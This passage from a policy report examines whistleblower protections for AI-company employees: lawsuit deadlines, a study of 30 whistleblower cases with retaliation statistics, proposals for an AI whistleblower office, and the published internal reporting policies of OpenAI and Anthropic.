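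Kim filed on 9 June 2026, more than 250 days after he lost his job, so he would have missed the AI bill's apparent 90-day deadline. California generally gives workers three years to sue under section 1102.5. Gruendel sued within 90 days of his dismissal, so he would have met either deadline.

For now, California law gives both men a way to demand internal documents and question their bosses under oath. Their lawsuits also led journalists to write about their warnings. Neither suit can force a company to change its product, though a costly verdict might lead it to do so.

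### Thirty well-known cases

Individual stories are a poor guide to how often whistleblowers suffer, because reporters choose the dramatic ones. To be more systematic, Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from 1970 onwards at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields on subjects such as the person's job, motives and treatment.

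The figures are ranges where the sources were unclear. The lower figure includes only confirmed cases, and the upper one adds every case that might qualify.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% |
| Money as a motive | 27% |
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
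| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The technology cases fit the pattern of reporting internally before going outside. Shultz, Zatko and Baig all told their bosses first. Beri and Baker also found that in at least 43% of cases the whistleblower had feared retaliation, and in at least 40% the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report. A law against retaliation does not address that doubt.

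The figure for anonymity is probably the least reliable. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, so a list of famous whistleblowers will miss most of them. The list also leaves out people whose reports led nowhere, and they may have suffered more or less retaliation than those in the sample. Even if these 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 confirmed cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

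Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, including strong security for its own computers and mandatory training so that AI staff know the office exists. They would consider paying whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC does, because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers. They would also offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats. For informants abroad, they suggest S visas, which go to foreigners who help American investigations. Congress caps these visas at 250 a year, so they could help only a few people.

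They also recommend a ban on retaliation like the one in Dodd-Frank, ideally with proactive enforcement. The case for proactive enforcement is stronger than the case for the ban. Their study does not compare people who had legal protection with people who did not. At least one person in the sample, John Barnett of Boeing, was already covered by a federal law, and he spent seven years waiting for it to help him. An office that could investigate a lab as soon as a worker reported a threat would add more protection than another right to complain afterwards.

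### Company channels

If AI companies' internal reporting channels worked well, most employees would never need whistleblower laws. Outsiders can judge these channels only by what the companies publish about them, which until recently was very little. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed seven leading AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

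OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, and the company has an anonymous "integrity hotline", which it mentioned in its response to the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. Anthropic put its main promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The October 2024 version promised:

- a way for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it;
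- protection from retaliation for people who do so;
- a route to the board if the report concerns that executive;
- no non-disparagement terms that stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

The last promise goes further than the AI bill, which would not protect public criticism. But the anonymous channel covers breaches of Anthropic's policy, so it may not cover a danger the policy does not address. An engineer at Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft worried about a model could also try the accounting channel that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, but the audit committee that runs it would probably have little idea what to do with the report.

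The companies made these promises themselves and can rewrite them, but the promises may still help a worker in court. A lab that publishes a ban on retaliation and then fires someone for using its hotline will struggle to justify the firing to a jury. The promises can also help the lab, because a published procedure makes it easier to justify firing someone who bypassed it, which is the reason OpenAI gave for its dismissals in 2026.

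There is almost no public evidence about whether anyone uses these channels. None of the AI companies discussed here regularly publishes how many safety reports it receives or what it does about them. The cases above suggest that people with serious concerns often go to a supervisor or the chief executive instead, perhaps because an anonymous report is hard to discuss and easy to ignore. But satisfied users of a hotline would not appear in such cases, because they would have no reason to sue or call a reporter.

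SB 53 will not supply the missing figures, because companies need to share internal reports only with their own officers and directors, and the Attorney General's yearly summary will cover reports made to the state. Companies could easily publish the figures themselves: the number of reports each year, how many were anonymous, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who reported still worked there a year later. A nervous engineer would learn more from the last figure than from any promise in the policy. A lab with only three or four reports would have to combine several years to avoid identifying anyone.
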